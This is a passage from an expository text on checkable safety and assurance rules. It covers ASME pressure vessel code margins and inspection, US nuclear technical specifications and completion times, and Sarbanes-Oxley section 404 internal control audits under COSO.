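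| 3.5 | 20,000 psi | 0.284 in |

The wall at the bottom of the table is 30 per cent thinner than the one at the top, and both comply with the code of their day. The requirement changed because the committee revised its view of how much margin is enough, not because the physics of the cylinder changed. ASME was already saying in the 1940s that its rules took account of experience and of advances in design and materials. A report that the Welding Research Council published in *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) led to proposals for lowering the margin in the code's alternative rules, known as Division 2, from 3.0 in stages to as little as 1.8. Lower and colleagues give 2.4 as the current divisor for one class of Division 2 vessel. Manufacturers who use Division 2 can build thinner walls because they must meet stricter requirements for materials, design and examination,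 which provide better knowledge of each vessel.

A smaller margin saves manufacturers money, and manufacturers sit on the committee. Two safeguards limit their influence. The committee publishes proposed rules for comment before adopting them, and ASME's *Rules for Construction of Pressure Vessels* (2015) describes the committee's membership as balanced among the interests concerned. Due process of this kind lets a practitioner presume that criteria are suitable, but it doesn't prove that 3.5 is the right margin.

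The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board was more cautious about the new figure. In 2007 it reaffirmed that nobody could recalculate an existing vessel using a higher stress than the code allowed when the vessel was built. This makes sense if the smaller margin is safe partly because newer vessels have better steel and more closely examined welds than old ones.

### From the drawing to the stamp

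A correct calculation doesn't make a tank safe if the plate is weak or the weld is bad, so the tank in the example must pass further checks before it leaves the factory. Lower and colleagues describe these checks as they stood in the 2021 edition.

The manufacturer must hold a certificate of authorisation from ASME, which it can get only by demonstrating a quality control system. Its designer does the calculation, and its purchasing staff then order plate that meets one of the code's material specifications. The steel mill certifies the test results for that plate, so the manufacturer does not have to assume that the steel justifies the value of S in the calculation.

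Boiler codes require tests of both the welding procedure and the welder. The manufacturer writes down the procedure, including the metals and heat treatment, and tests a sample joint to show that it produces the required strength. Each welder then makes a test piece, which an examiner may bend or X-ray, to show that he or she can follow the procedure and produce a sound weld. If the manufacturer later changes an essential part of the procedure beyond the range it has tested, it must test the procedure again.

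The manufacturer fills the finished tank with water and raises the pressure to at least 1.3 times the working pressure, or 260 psi in the example, with an adjustment if the tank will run hot. The 1992 edition required 1.5 times, or 300 psi. The test mainly finds leaks, but a bulge can also reveal a design error, poor material or a defective weld, and the inspector may reject a tank that is visibly and permanently distorted.

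The authorised inspector has the same role as the practitioner in an assurance engagement. The inspector works for an accredited inspection agency rather than the manufacturer, except where a company builds vessels only for its own use. Unlike most auditors, the inspector can act before the product reaches anyone who depends on it. The manufacturer may not stamp the tank with ASME's mark, which appears beside the maximum working pressure, without the inspector's approval. A buyer or state official who finds the stamp can rely on it without repeating the calculation. Where the law requires code construction, an owner can't save money by buying a tank that skipped these checks.

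### Questions the text did not settle

Boiler design, like the business transactions that worried Charles Couchman, keeps producing cases that no drafter foresaw. ASME handles them through a standing procedure, which it set out in the 1943 edition of the code. Anyone with a question about the code had to submit it in writing and in full detail. A subcommittee studied the question and recommended an answer, and the main committee voted. If the answer was of general interest, ASME published it in its magazine so that other manufacturers and inspectors could follow the same interpretation.

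The modern code distinguishes between two kinds of reply. An interpretation clarifies an existing rule and cannot add a requirement. If the committee finds that the words don't convey what it meant, it issues an interpretation of its intent and revises the text. A code case permits an alternative or an addition to the rules. For example, a manufacturer that wants to use a new alloy may get a code case that allows it under set conditions, which are binding on anyone who uses the case. The committee can then gain experience with the alloy before deciding whether to add it to the code. Not every state accepts code cases automatically.

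The codes still require some judgment. Where the code gives no details, the manufacturer must propose a design as safe as those the rules provide, subject to the inspector's acceptance. That provision appeared in the 1943 edition and was still there in 2021. The National Board points out that the ordinary pressure vessel rules tell designers to consider uneven heating, loads from connected pipes, earthquakes and wind, but contain few formulas for doing so.

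### Explosions after the code

The available counts are poor evidence of whether boiler explosions became rarer under the code. The National Board recorded 2,612 boiler and pressure vessel incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. These figures are not comparable with the 170 explosions of 1880, because an incident need not be catastrophic, the counts include pressure vessels as well as boilers, and the Board standardised its reporting only in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* (2002).

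*Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, describes catastrophic failures as rare and credits codes and standards. That explanation is harder to accept than the rarity itself, because much else changed over the same period. Steel became more uniform, welded seams replaced riveted ones, and electric motors let many factories do without a boiler. Insurers had also been inspecting boilers for almost half a century before the code's first edition in 1915. Explosions might well have declined after that without any code.

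A better test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early with those in states that adopted it late. It would need state counts of both boilers and explosions, which national totals do not provide. The code probably prevented some explosions, since it rules out shells that are too thin for their pressure, but these figures cannot be used to estimate how many.

In December 1910, after Massachusetts's own boiler rules had taken effect, a second-hand locomotive boiler exploded at an ice company's plant in Pittsfield and killed 17 people. A state inspector had approved it for 70 psi that spring, but a faulty gauge hid that the pressure had risen beyond what the boiler could bear. Rules for building boilers do little about an instrument that fails later. Lower and colleagues stress that ASME's construction rules stop applying once a vessel enters service, when corrosion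 and cracking begin. Separate codes cover inspection after that point. The federal safety rules for gas pipelines and liquefied natural gas plants incorporate the construction code but do not require inspections under either of the two main inspection codes.

### Why boilers suited a code

Boilers were an unusually good subject for codification. Engineers understood the main way a shell fails: pressure stretches the metal until it tears. They could also measure everything in the formula before anyone fired the boiler. Manufacturers built the same few shapes, mainly cylinders, so one formula served many vessels. Explosions were common enough, at well over a hundred a year in one country, for insurers and engineers to see which designs and practices kept failing. They could also study failure cheaply and safely by pulling a strip of plate apart in a testing machine.

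The rules are weaker or more cautious where those advantages are missing. The 1943 edition was meant for pressures up to about 3,000 psi, and the committee acknowledged that higher pressures might need different or additional rules. For fatigue, or cracking from repeated loading, the code relies on laboratory tests but applies a safety factor of 20 to the number of load cycles and two to the stress. Corrosion is harder still because the danger depends on what each owner puts in the tank. Some alloys crack suddenly when exposed to small amounts of a particular chemical that would otherwise hardly affect them. The code sets no mandatory corrosion allowance and makes the user responsible for choosing a material that suits the contents.

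## How nuclear technical specifications make safe operation checkable

A boiler code mostly governs how a vessel is built, but a nuclear reactor also needs rules for daily operation, because pumps wear out, tanks lose water and somebody may leave a valve closed. In the United States these rules are the plant's technical specifications, which are operating limits, tests and required actions attached to its licence. The licensee, the company that holds the licence, cannot change them without approval from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). British nuclear regulation relies more on goals that the operating company must show it has met, whereas American specifications set out which equipment must work and how many hours operators have to fix it if it fails.

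### From accident analysis to operating limit

Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*, requires a plant's technical specifications to come from its safety analysis report. In that report, the company analyzes the accidents the plant must withstand, known as design basis accidents, such as a break in a pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water.

Each calculation rests on assumptions, for example that a storage tank is full when the pipe breaks and that a pump then delivers the water. The result does not apply if the tank is half empty, so the assumption becomes a limit that the licensee has to keep. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives a simple example. If the analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 psi in the reactor's cooling system, the specifications impose a limit of 1,325 psi.

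The rule sorts the contents of technical specifications into categories. The examples below are based on the 2021 revision of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors, a template in which each plant replaces many of the figures with its own.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Bounds on important variables that protect the barriers holding in radioactivity | Pressure in the reactor's cooling system of no more than 2,735 psi |
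| Limiting safety system settings | The points at which automatic protection acts, set so that it acts before the plant exceeds a safety limit | A lower pressure at which the reactor shuts down automatically |
| Limiting conditions for operation | The lowest equipment capability or performance level required for safe operation | Two working sets of emergency cooling equipment |
| Surveillance requirements | Tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant is within its limits | A check of valve positions every 31 days |
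| Design features | Materials and layouts that would significantly affect safety if someone altered them | The arrangement of stored fuel |
| Administrative controls | Organisation, procedures, records, review and reporting | Staff qualifications |

The consequences depend on the category. A licensee that exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. When the plant does not meet a limiting condition for operation, the licensee must "shut down the reactor or follow any remedial action permitted by the technical specifications". Allowing remedial action makes the system practical because a plant has too many pumps, valves and instruments to shut down whenever one fails, and an abrupt shutdown also disturbs the plant. The specifications therefore state in advance how long the plant may run with each kind of fault.

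### One failed pump, hour by hour

The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) injects water into the reactor if the normal cooling water escapes. It has two trains, each a set of pumps, valves and pipes that can do the job alone. The limiting condition in the Westinghouse template reads in full: "Two ECCS trains shall be OPERABLE." It applies whenever the reactor is running, starting up or in hot standby, a state in which the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still at 350°F or more.

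| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. One or more trains are inoperable | Restore them | 72 hours |
| B. The licensee has not completed action A in time | Reach hot standby, then hot shutdown (between 350°F and 200°F) | 6 hours for hot standby, 12 hours for hot shutdown |
| C. The flow available is less than one working train would supply | Follow the general shutdown rule | Immediately |

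Suppose a pump fails a test and the senior operator on shift declares its train inoperable at 8 a.m. on Monday. The crew has until 8 a.m. on Thursday to repair it. If they miss that deadline, they must have the reactor in hot standby by 2 p.m. that day and in hot shutdown by 8 p.m., when a separate specification for shutdown replaces this one. If they finish the repair on Thursday afternoon, they can stop the shutdown.

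Condition C allows no time for repairs. If both trains fail completely at 8 a.m., the general rule gives the crew one hour to begin shutting down, seven hours to reach hot standby and 13 hours to reach hot shutdown, so the plant must be in hot shutdown by 9 p.m. If each train has lost a different part but together they can still supply as much water as one complete train, Condition C does not apply and the crew has 72 hours to make repairs.

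The template also covers overlapping faults. Suppose the second train develops a minor fault on Wednesday at 8 p.m., 60 hours after the first, and the crew repairs the first train before its deadline. A fresh 72 hours for the second train would run until Saturday at 8 p.m., but the NRC caps the repair time at 24 hours past the original deadline, so the crew has until 8 a.m. on Friday. If each fault started a new 72-hour period, a plant could run for weeks with one train or the other always out of service.

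Surveillance requirements tell the licensee how to look for faults. These are some of the tests for emergency cooling, with the template's typical intervals:

- Every 31 days, staff check that valves in the flow path are in the correct position and that pipes prone to trapping gas are sufficiently full of water.
- At intervals set by a separate testing programme, they check that each pump develops the required pressure.
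- Every 18 months, they send a real or simulated emergency signal and check that the pumps start and the valves move.

A failed test counts as a failure to meet the limiting condition, even if nobody needs the pump that day. The NRC allows routine tests to run late by up to a quarter of the interval. Under that rule, the factory owner who had to test a sprinkler pump every 92 days could test as late as day 115.

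If staff discover they missed a test, they may delay declaring the equipment inoperable while they carry it out. The delay can last up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer. They may delay only if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and they must evaluate the risk of any delay longer than 24 hours.

The template also defines ordinary words. One section covers AND and OR, and explains how indentation determines whether a crew must complete several actions or may choose among them. Another defines "immediately" as without delay and in a controlled manner. An inspector with the control room log and the test records can therefore determine whether the crew met each deadline, and a second inspector should reach the same answer.

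### The reasons behind the numbers

If a specification allows 72 hours to repair a pump, an inspector can verify conformity by confirming that the crew finished in 70. Whether 72 hours is a safe limit is a question of adequacy, and the reasoning behind the limit is recorded in a companion document called the bases. The federal rule requires an applicant to submit a summary of the reasons for its specifications, but that summary does not become part of them.

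In an interim policy statement of February 1987, reproduced with Jordan's *Minutes of CRGR Meeting No. 196* (1991), the NRC listed the questions that the bases should answer. For the emergency cooling specification they would include these:

- Why does the requirement belong in the specifications at all?
- Why are two trains the least that the plant can safely run with?
- What justifies running on reduced equipment for the time allowed?
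- What does each test verify, and why at that interval?

The NRC accepted that a number might come from engineering judgment, past experience or risk analysis, but it wanted the source stated in the bases. This makes the numbers easier to challenge. An engineer who disagrees with a 72-hour limit can dispute the stated reason, and a licensee that wants a longer time has to show why that reason no longer holds.

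The bases also help people interpret the specifications. In its training manual, the NRC tells staff always to read the bases before reaching a final conclusion, partly because they may explain what counts as operable. Yet a licensee can revise the bases without amending its licence, unless the change raises a new safety question that requires NRC review. Part of the meaning of a binding requirement is therefore in a document that is easier to change than the requirement.

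### Twenty-seven years of revision

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made technical specifications part of every reactor licence but left most of their content to the regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission, which the NRC later replaced, issued the rule governing that content in December 1968. For older licences that had no designated specifications, the rule treats the entire safety analysis report as the specifications.

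At first each plant wrote its own technical specifications. These covered the required categories, but according to the NRC's training manual, their technical content varied greatly, and so did how plant staff and NRC inspectors interpreted them. In the 1970s the NRC began to issue standard specifications, with one set for each manufacturer's reactor design. New plants used them as templates, and many older plants converted to them.

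The standard sets made the specifications more uniform but not shorter. The rule described categories of content but gave no test for what was important enough to include, so by the 1980s the specifications had come to include nearly every NRC requirement on how to operate a reactor. Every change to them needed a licence amendment, and applications for amendments had risen several-fold since 1969. Although the added criteria made the plants easier to audit on paper, the NRC concluded in 1987 that their volume was distracting its own staff and the licensees from the more important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety".

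The NRC had tried to fix this in 1982 by proposing to split the specifications into two classes, only one of which would need its approval for every change. It deferred the proposal, partly because it could not define which requirements belonged in which class. After two further studies, one by its own staff and one by an industry group, it adopted three criteria in the 1987 policy statement. It added a fourth in its final statement of July 1993, which Grimes (1994) enclosed with a letter to a member of the public. Under the current rule, a limiting condition is necessary for anything that meets at least one of the four:

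1. Instruments that detect a significant deterioration of the reactor's pressurised cooling system and show it in the control room.
2. A variable, design feature or operating restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point, such as the amount of water in a tank.
3. Equipment on which the plant mainly relies to limit the consequences of an accident, such as the emergency cooling trains.
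4. Equipment that operating experience or risk analysis has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

The fourth criterion addresses the weakness that limits derived from an accident analysis cover only the accidents somebody analysed. The NRC acknowledged that features outside the standard analyses sometimes contribute significantly to the risk of a core melt. To account for this, in 1987 it named four extra systems that licensees should keep in their specifications. The 1993 version replaced that list with a general test.

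The NRC described the original three criteria as objective, but they still needed interpretation, and reviewers could see where the wording was unclear only after trying the criteria on real requirements. Before the NRC's staff could tell the groups representing plant owners in May 1988 which requirements had to stay, they had to settle seven questions about what the criteria meant. They decided, for instance, that the first criterion covered instruments that detect an actual leak but not those that might give early warning of one, such as seismic sensors. They also decided that the second criterion, which then mentioned only "process variables" like pressure and temperature, should include some design features and operating restrictions. The final statement incorporated both points.

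Jordan, who chaired the NRC committee that reviewed new reactor requirements, recorded a briefing in December 1990 on the rewriting of the specifications. The draft ran to about 15,000 pages and included about 4,000 changes to the specifications. The slides listed some 120 participants from the NRC, its contractors and the industry. The new specifications moved 40 per cent of the requirements into other documents that the licensees controlled.

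The NRC published the improved sets in September 1992. The Westinghouse specifications run to 432 pages without their bases, according to the NRC's catalogue. The four criteria became law in July 1995, nearly 27 years after the original rule. Existing plants did not have to convert. According to its *Technical Specifications* page, the NRC encourages them to do so and keeps updating the standard sets through approved generic changes, known as "travelers". A licensee can cite an approved traveler when applying for the same change, which shortens the review.

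### Limits moved out of the licence

Marvin Lewis, a Philadelphia resident, wrote to the NRC's chairman to object to moving operating limits from the technical specifications to the safety analysis report. He argued that a licensee could then change a limit without applying for a licence amendment, and that interested parties would lose their opportunity to intervene.

Grimes, a director in the NRC's reactor office, replied in February 1994 that the specifications would keep the limits needed to prevent an immediate threat to public health and safety. Established processes would control the rest. The main one was section 50.59 of the federal rules, under which a licensee checks its own proposed plant changes against criteria for when the NRC must approve them first. NRC inspectors would monitor the procedures that fell outside the specifications. Grimes said the agency welcomed public comments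 as it issued notices, but he did not explain how an outsider could contest a change that needed no amendment and therefore no amendment notice.

Others agreed with Lewis. Of the 29 people and organisations that commented on the interim policy, 25 generally supported it, but 23 of the 29 represented the industry. The three opponents worried mainly that relocated requirements would be less enforceable. The Commission conceded that some requirements would no longer be directly enforceable, as technical specifications are, but argued that weaker control was appropriate because they mattered less to safety.

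That argument depends on the quality of the licensees' own assessments, about which the NRC had doubts. At the December 1990 meeting, Jordan's committee considered a proposal to remove lists of acceptable equipment response times from the specifications. It asked the staff how they could conclude that safety would not decrease, given known weaknesses in the section 50.59 process. The NRC made its acceptance of the improved specifications conditional on a better assessment process, based on industry-written guidance. In 1992 it gave its inspectors new instructions for checking the results. These measures addressed the risk of careless changes but did not restore the public's right to intervene, so Lewis was correct on that point even if every relocated limit was minor.

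### Completion times that follow the risk

A fixed 72-hour allowance is easy to check but takes little account of the rest of the plant. Losing one cooling train is more dangerous when an emergency generator is also under repair. Since the mid-1980s the NRC has approved changes to specifications based partly on probabilistic risk assessment, which combines component failure rates to estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core. The 2021 Westinghouse template lets a plant with an approved programme use a risk-informed completion time for many faults, including an inoperable emergency cooling train.

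In simplified form, the calculation is:

**Allowed time in years = 10⁻⁵ / rise in yearly core damage frequency**

The time a plant may run with equipment out of service is the extra chance of core damage it may accept from the outage, one in 100,000, divided by the rise in its yearly core damage frequency. Suppose the model estimates a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year with everything working and 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year with one train out. The rise is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, so the formula gives 0.056 years, or about 20 days. If the frequency had only doubled, to 4 × 10⁻⁵, the formula would give half a year. The NRC's training manual sets a limit of 30 days whatever the result, which prevents a plant from leaving a fault unrepaired indefinitely because the estimated risk is low.

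A licensee also may not choose to take every train of a required system out of service and then rely on a calculated time. The licensee must recalculate that time if the state of the plant changes. It must do this before planned work, and within 12 hours of an unexpected failure or within the fixed completion time, whichever is shorter. If the new result is less than the time already passed, the shutdown deadlines begin at once.

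These calculated times fit the actual hazard better than fixed ones, but they are harder to audit. An inspector can check a fixed time with only a log and a clock, but checking a calculated one also requires knowing whether the model includes the right equipment and failure rates. An analyst who estimated the rise in risk at twice the figure above would allow ten days instead of 20, and an inspector could not tell from the log which estimate was right.

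The NRC has been cautious about using risk assessments to remove requirements. Its 1993 statement did not let licensees delete a limiting condition that met one of the first three criteria solely because a risk assessment had found it unimportant. The fourth criterion, however, allowed a risk assessment to add a requirement.

### What "operable" leaves to judgment

These deadlines apply only once someone has decided that a piece of equipment is inoperable. The NRC defines a system as operable when it is "capable of performing its specified safety function(s)" and when the supporting equipment it needs, such as power, controls, cooling water and lubrication, also works. Under this definition, a licensee cannot count a working pump as operable if it has no electricity. The definition does not specify how confident anyone must be that the pump is capable.

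Suppose a technician finds oil dripping from an emergency cooling pump that passed its last test. In an accident the pump might have to run for days. One engineer measures the drip and calculates that the oil will last long enough. Another suspects that the leak will worsen once the pump is hot and under load. They disagree about whether the pump is operable, even though they have read the same definition and seen the same leak. If the pump is operable, no deadline applies; otherwise the crew has 72 hours to repair it.

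The specifications reduce disagreement about whether a pump is operable but can't remove it. A pump that fails a test is inoperable, but a pass is weaker evidence because tests are occasional and check only certain functions. A known defect can also make a pump inoperable between tests. The definition of operability doesn't help with defects nobody has looked for, such as the corrosion that went unnoticed for years in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

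The completion time normally starts when a senior licensed operator on shift determines that the plant does not meet the limiting condition. The operator works for the company that would lose money in a shutdown, but holds a personal licence from the NRC. An inspector who later reviews the leaking pump can verify to the minute when the operator made that determination, but needs to understand pumps to judge whether the operator should have made it a day earlier.

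## Auditing a company's controls: Sarbanes-Oxley and COSO

An auditor who watches the count at the camphor warehouse checks the number of cases on the shelves that day. The wholesaler also has a process for keeping its records accurate all year. A clerk logs each delivery, a manager compares the log with the invoices, and only two people have keys. Accountants call this kind of process internal control. Since 2004, auditors of larger American public companies have had to give an opinion on a company's internal controls as well as on its accounts.

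The auditor's opinion on the controls can differ from its opinion on the accounts. A company with poor controls may still publish accurate accounts, perhaps because its auditor caught the errors in time. The current standard for these audits, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), therefore requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works from an absence of errors in the accounts.

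### A duty without a framework

Auditors considered companies' internal controls long before the law addressed them. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) explains that as auditors moved from detailed testing to sampling, they had to consider how far they could trust the system that produced the records. If a control was sound, they could test fewer transactions.

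The legal duty grew out of Watergate. From 1973 the special prosecutor's work alerted the SEC to companies that had used corporate money for illegal political contributions, and the SEC then found that undisclosed, questionable payments were widespread at home and abroad. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. It required public companies to maintain internal accounting controls "sufficient to provide reasonable assurances" of four things:

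- Transactions follow management's authorisation.
- The records are good enough to prepare accounts under GAAP and to keep track of assets.
- Only people with management's authorisation have access to assets.
- The company compares its records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals and acts on any differences.

Congress took these provisions from an existing auditing standard, but no agreed framework existed for judging whether a company's controls were sufficient. A wholesaler that counted its camphor monthly and one that counted it every two years could both claim their intervals were reasonable.

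In 1985 a private commission, known as the Treadway Commission, began studying fraudulent financial reporting. In 1987 it recommended that its sponsors, five associations of accountants, internal auditors and finance executives, reconcile the competing definitions of internal control. Their joint committee, COSO, published *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* in 1992, 15 years after the 1977 act. COSO defined internal control as a process, carried out by a company's board, managers and staff, for gaining reasonable assurance about three kinds of objective: effective and efficient operations, reliable financial reporting, and compliance with the law. It divided the process into five components.

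| Component | At the camphor wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Control environment | The board expects honest records and punishes false ones |
| Risk assessment | Managers work out how stock could go missing |
| Control activities | Two people count the cases and sign the sheet |
| Information and communication | The count reaches the accounts department |
| Monitoring | An internal auditor checks that the counts take place |

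COSO's 2013 revision kept the five components and set out 17 principles under them. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022) quotes COSO's explanation that business and operating environments had changed since 1992. The principles make each component more definite, but they are meant for organisations of every kind and don't cover details such as how often a wholesaler should count its camphor. ICAEW's view that COSO is not suitable as criteria on its own is therefore understandable. American auditors supply the missing detail with control objectives, which are specific targets derived from the financial statements.

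### Section 404

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess in each annual report whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of the year. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to report on that assessment.

The SEC first proposed to define internal control by reference to an auditing standard. Of the 25 commenters on the definition, 14 opposed it. Several complained that the auditing standard gave managers no measure of whether their controls were effective, and the American Bar Association doubted that the rules could work without one. The final rules require managers to name the framework they used, which must be "suitable, recognized" in FindLaw's summary. The auditor must use the same framework, and the model report in the PCAOB's standard gives COSO as the example.

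Some commenters wanted the SEC's rule to cover risk management and corporate governance as well. The SEC declined, partly because even the narrower rule would be expensive and partly because auditors had not traditionally tested controls outside financial reporting. As a result, the mandatory audit mainly covers financial reporting, one of COSO's three kinds of objective, although it also covers the protection of assets where a loss could materially affect the accounts.

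### From Auditing Standard 2 to Auditing Standard 5

The PCAOB adopted Auditing Standard 2, its first standard for these audits, on 9 March 2004 (SEC, 2004). The first companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November. The standard defined a material weakness, the kind of defect that makes controls ineffective, as one or more significant deficiencies that left "more than a remote likelihood" that a material misstatement would not be prevented or detected (quoted in Ge and McVay, 2005).

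In 2007 the PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard 2 with Auditing Standard 5, since renumbered AS 2201. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that the PCAOB wanted to match new SEC guidance for managers and to remove procedures it considered unnecessary for an effective audit. The SEC expected its guidance to spare companies excessive costs, according to Cramer, a GAO lawyer who reported on the SEC's rule.

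Under the new standard, auditors work from the top down. They begin with the financial statements, identify the accounts where a material error is reasonably possible, and test only the controls that matter to those accounts. The standard also changed the likelihood in the definition to a "reasonable possibility". Accountants call an event reasonably possible if its chance is more than remote but less than likely, so the threshold hardly moved, but the new wording was harder to misread as covering every conceivable error.

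### One control, from risk to opinion

Suppose a manufacturer records $60 million of sales in the last week of December, and its auditor would treat a $5 million error in revenue as material. The manufacturer's sales count as revenue when the goods leave the factory. Its sales staff earn bonuses based on the year's total sales, so they have a reason to record January's sales in December.

| Step | In this example |
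|---|---|
| Assertion in the accounts | The recorded sales took place during the year |
| Control objective | Every recorded sale left the factory in the month in which the company recorded it |
| Control | Before each month's books close, an accountant outside the sales department compares every sale with the carrier's dated receipt and reverses any that left late |
| Design test | The auditor follows a sale from order to ledger, questions the staff, and considers whether the comparison would catch a late shipment |
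| Operating test | The auditor picks 40 approved sales and repeats the comparison |
| Deviation | Three of the 40 have no receipt; the accountant was busy and took the sales staff's word |
| Severity | The auditor judges how likely an error is to get through and how large it could be |
| Conclusion | The deficiency is a material weakness |
| Opinion | Adverse: the company did not maintain effective internal control |

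The operating test checks conformity, and the design test checks adequacy in a limited sense. For the operating test, the PCAOB ranks repeating a control as the strongest evidence, followed by inspecting documents, observing staff and asking questions. Asking questions is never enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective.

Under the standard, a control can be effective even if it sometimes fails, so three missing receipts do not prove that this one is ineffective. The auditor has to find out why it failed. Here the cause is serious because the accountant relied on the people the control was supposed to check.

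The auditor then judges severity by likelihood and magnitude. Likelihood means whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will let an error through. The auditor considers how vulnerable the account is to fraud and whether other controls overlap with this one, but doesn't have to estimate a percentage. Magnitude depends partly on the sums exposed. If a twelfth of the sales recorded in the last week of December were for goods that left in January, the error would be $5 million. Even if the goods in all three sales without receipts turn out to have left on time, that would not clear the control, because severity depends on whether an error could get through.

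Another control might make the problem less severe. For example, the finance director might investigate whenever monthly sales differ from the forecast by more than $8 million. That threshold is too high, because a $5 million error could go unnoticed. If the threshold were $2 million, and there were evidence that the director had followed up the differences, the auditor might decide that the missing receipts were not a material weakness.

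Competent auditors could still disagree. One might think it far-fetched that a twelfth of the week's sales would be early, especially if the three failures involved small orders. Another might reply that, with bonuses at stake, nobody was in a position to stop it. The standard offers a further test, whether prudent officials would be satisfied with the assurance they had, but applying it takes just as much judgment. It also lists four indicators of material weakness, some of which are much easier to establish. The four are fraud by senior managers, a restatement that corrects a material error, a material error that the auditor found and the controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the board's audit committee.

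A single material weakness requires the auditor to publish an adverse opinion, even if every other control works. The auditor need only report a significant deficiency, which is less severe but still important, in writing to the company's managers and audit committee. Investors learn of a defect from the auditor's report only if it meets the test for a material weakness, which is the hardest test for anyone else to check.

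The opinion describes the controls on one date, so it could have been favourable if the manufacturer had repaired this control in September and the auditor had been able to test the new version for long enough. The accounts may pass despite the adverse opinion if the auditor checks the December shipments directly and finds them correct.

A favourable opinion also does not rule out fraud. The PCAOB acknowledges that people can collude to get around controls and that managers can override them. The president of McKesson & Robbins and his brothers did both.

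### Costs and first results

Nobody knows exactly what these audits cost, because auditors rarely bill for them separately. GAO compared total audit fees at 96 companies from 2019 to 2023. Those that needed an auditor's report on their controls paid 19 per cent more than those that did not. When a company lost its exemption, its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, that year and then generally levelled off. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all public companies. Studies it reviewed found that compliance costs are a larger share of assets at small companies than at large ones.

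Congress and the SEC responded to such complaints with exemptions. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands need only the managers' assessment, as do many with low revenue and some that have recently gone public.

In the first year, auditors gave adverse opinions on controls at 15.8 per cent of the companies they reported on, according to *SOX 404 Disclosures*, a nineteen-year review of the filings. The rate fell every year until 2011, stayed between 4.2 and 6.8 per cent until 2019, and was 7.6 per cent in 2022. Companies new to the requirement do worse. Audit Analytics found that 28.4 per cent of first-time auditor reports for 2021 were adverse.

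The early fall is consistent with companies fixing their controls, but also with auditors becoming less willing to report weaknesses, and the rates alone can't distinguish the two. A company that discloses a weakness also may not fix it. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, which covers the twenty years to 2025, reports that 76 per cent of the adverse management reports in 2025 were repeats. A shortage of trained accounting staff, which is expensive for a small company to remedy, appeared in 83.6 per cent of them.

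### Weaknesses that nobody reported

A better test starts with companies whose controls are known to have failed. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) studied companies that had restated their accounts to correct errors traceable to control weaknesses. Only 32.4 per cent of them had reported a material weakness when they published the faulty accounts, and that share declined over time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective.

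Incentives seem to explain part of this. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report their weaknesses, as were those that paid their auditors more for services other than the audit. Companies were more likely to report them when the auditor had put in more effort, or when the auditor or the managers had recently changed.

The 32.4 per cent figure probably understates how well the system works overall. A company that reported a weakness and fixed it in time may never have needed to restate, so it would not be in the sample. Hindsight also makes a weakness easier to see, and a restatement is itself one of the PCAOB's indicators of a material weakness. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies with weaknesses that never led to a restatement. The finding is still damaging, because investors most needed a warning in the cases it covers.

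Companies also had little to fear from staying silent about weaknesses in their controls. A later study by Rice, Weber and Wu, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, covered 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News, 134 of them, about a fifth, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement. Penalties were more likely for companies that had reported weaknesses than for those that had not, according to the American Accounting Association. Reporting a weakness may make it harder for managers to claim later that they didn't know about it.

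It is less clear how much the auditor's involvement improves the accounts. In 2013 GAO found that exempt companies generally had to restate their accounts at a higher rate than non-exempt ones. It later examined a sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, and found that 41 of 56 exempt companies (73 per cent) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of 44 non-exempt ones (59 per cent). Companies whose controls were audited did better in both comparisons, but exempt companies are also smaller and have fewer accountants, which might explain the difference.

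### Opinions without enough evidence

The PCAOB's *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) covers 309 audits by eight large firms. In 46 of them, or 15 per cent, the auditor had issued an opinion on the company's controls without enough evidence to support it. In 39 of those 46, the opinion on the accounts was also unsupported, partly because auditors had relied on controls they had not properly checked and so did fewer direct tests of the accounts. The rate of unsupported control opinions rose to about 22 per cent in the 2011 inspections.

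Many of the failures involved management reviews, such as a monthly meeting at which senior staff compare results with the budget. Some auditors read the meeting notes to confirm that the right people had attended and discussed the right accounts. This showed that the meeting had taken place, but not that anyone there would have noticed a $5 million error. In one company the finance chief and controller reviewed differences from the forecast, but nobody had specified how large a difference needed a documented explanation, which left an auditor little to test the review against.

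Auditors also had trouble judging the severity of deficiencies. One audit team decided that a second control made up for a deficiency, even though that control had missed an error larger than the team's materiality figure. The PCAOB's standard gave the team a usable criterion, but the team didn't apply it.

An unsupported audit opinion can still be correct, and the PCAOB stressed that its findings did not mean the companies' controls were inadequate. It also found no significant deficiencies in many of the control audits it reviewed. But in October 2013 the PCAOB issued an alert because, as The Accountant reported, inspectors had continued to find similarly high levels of deficiencies after 2010.

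### What the accounts supply

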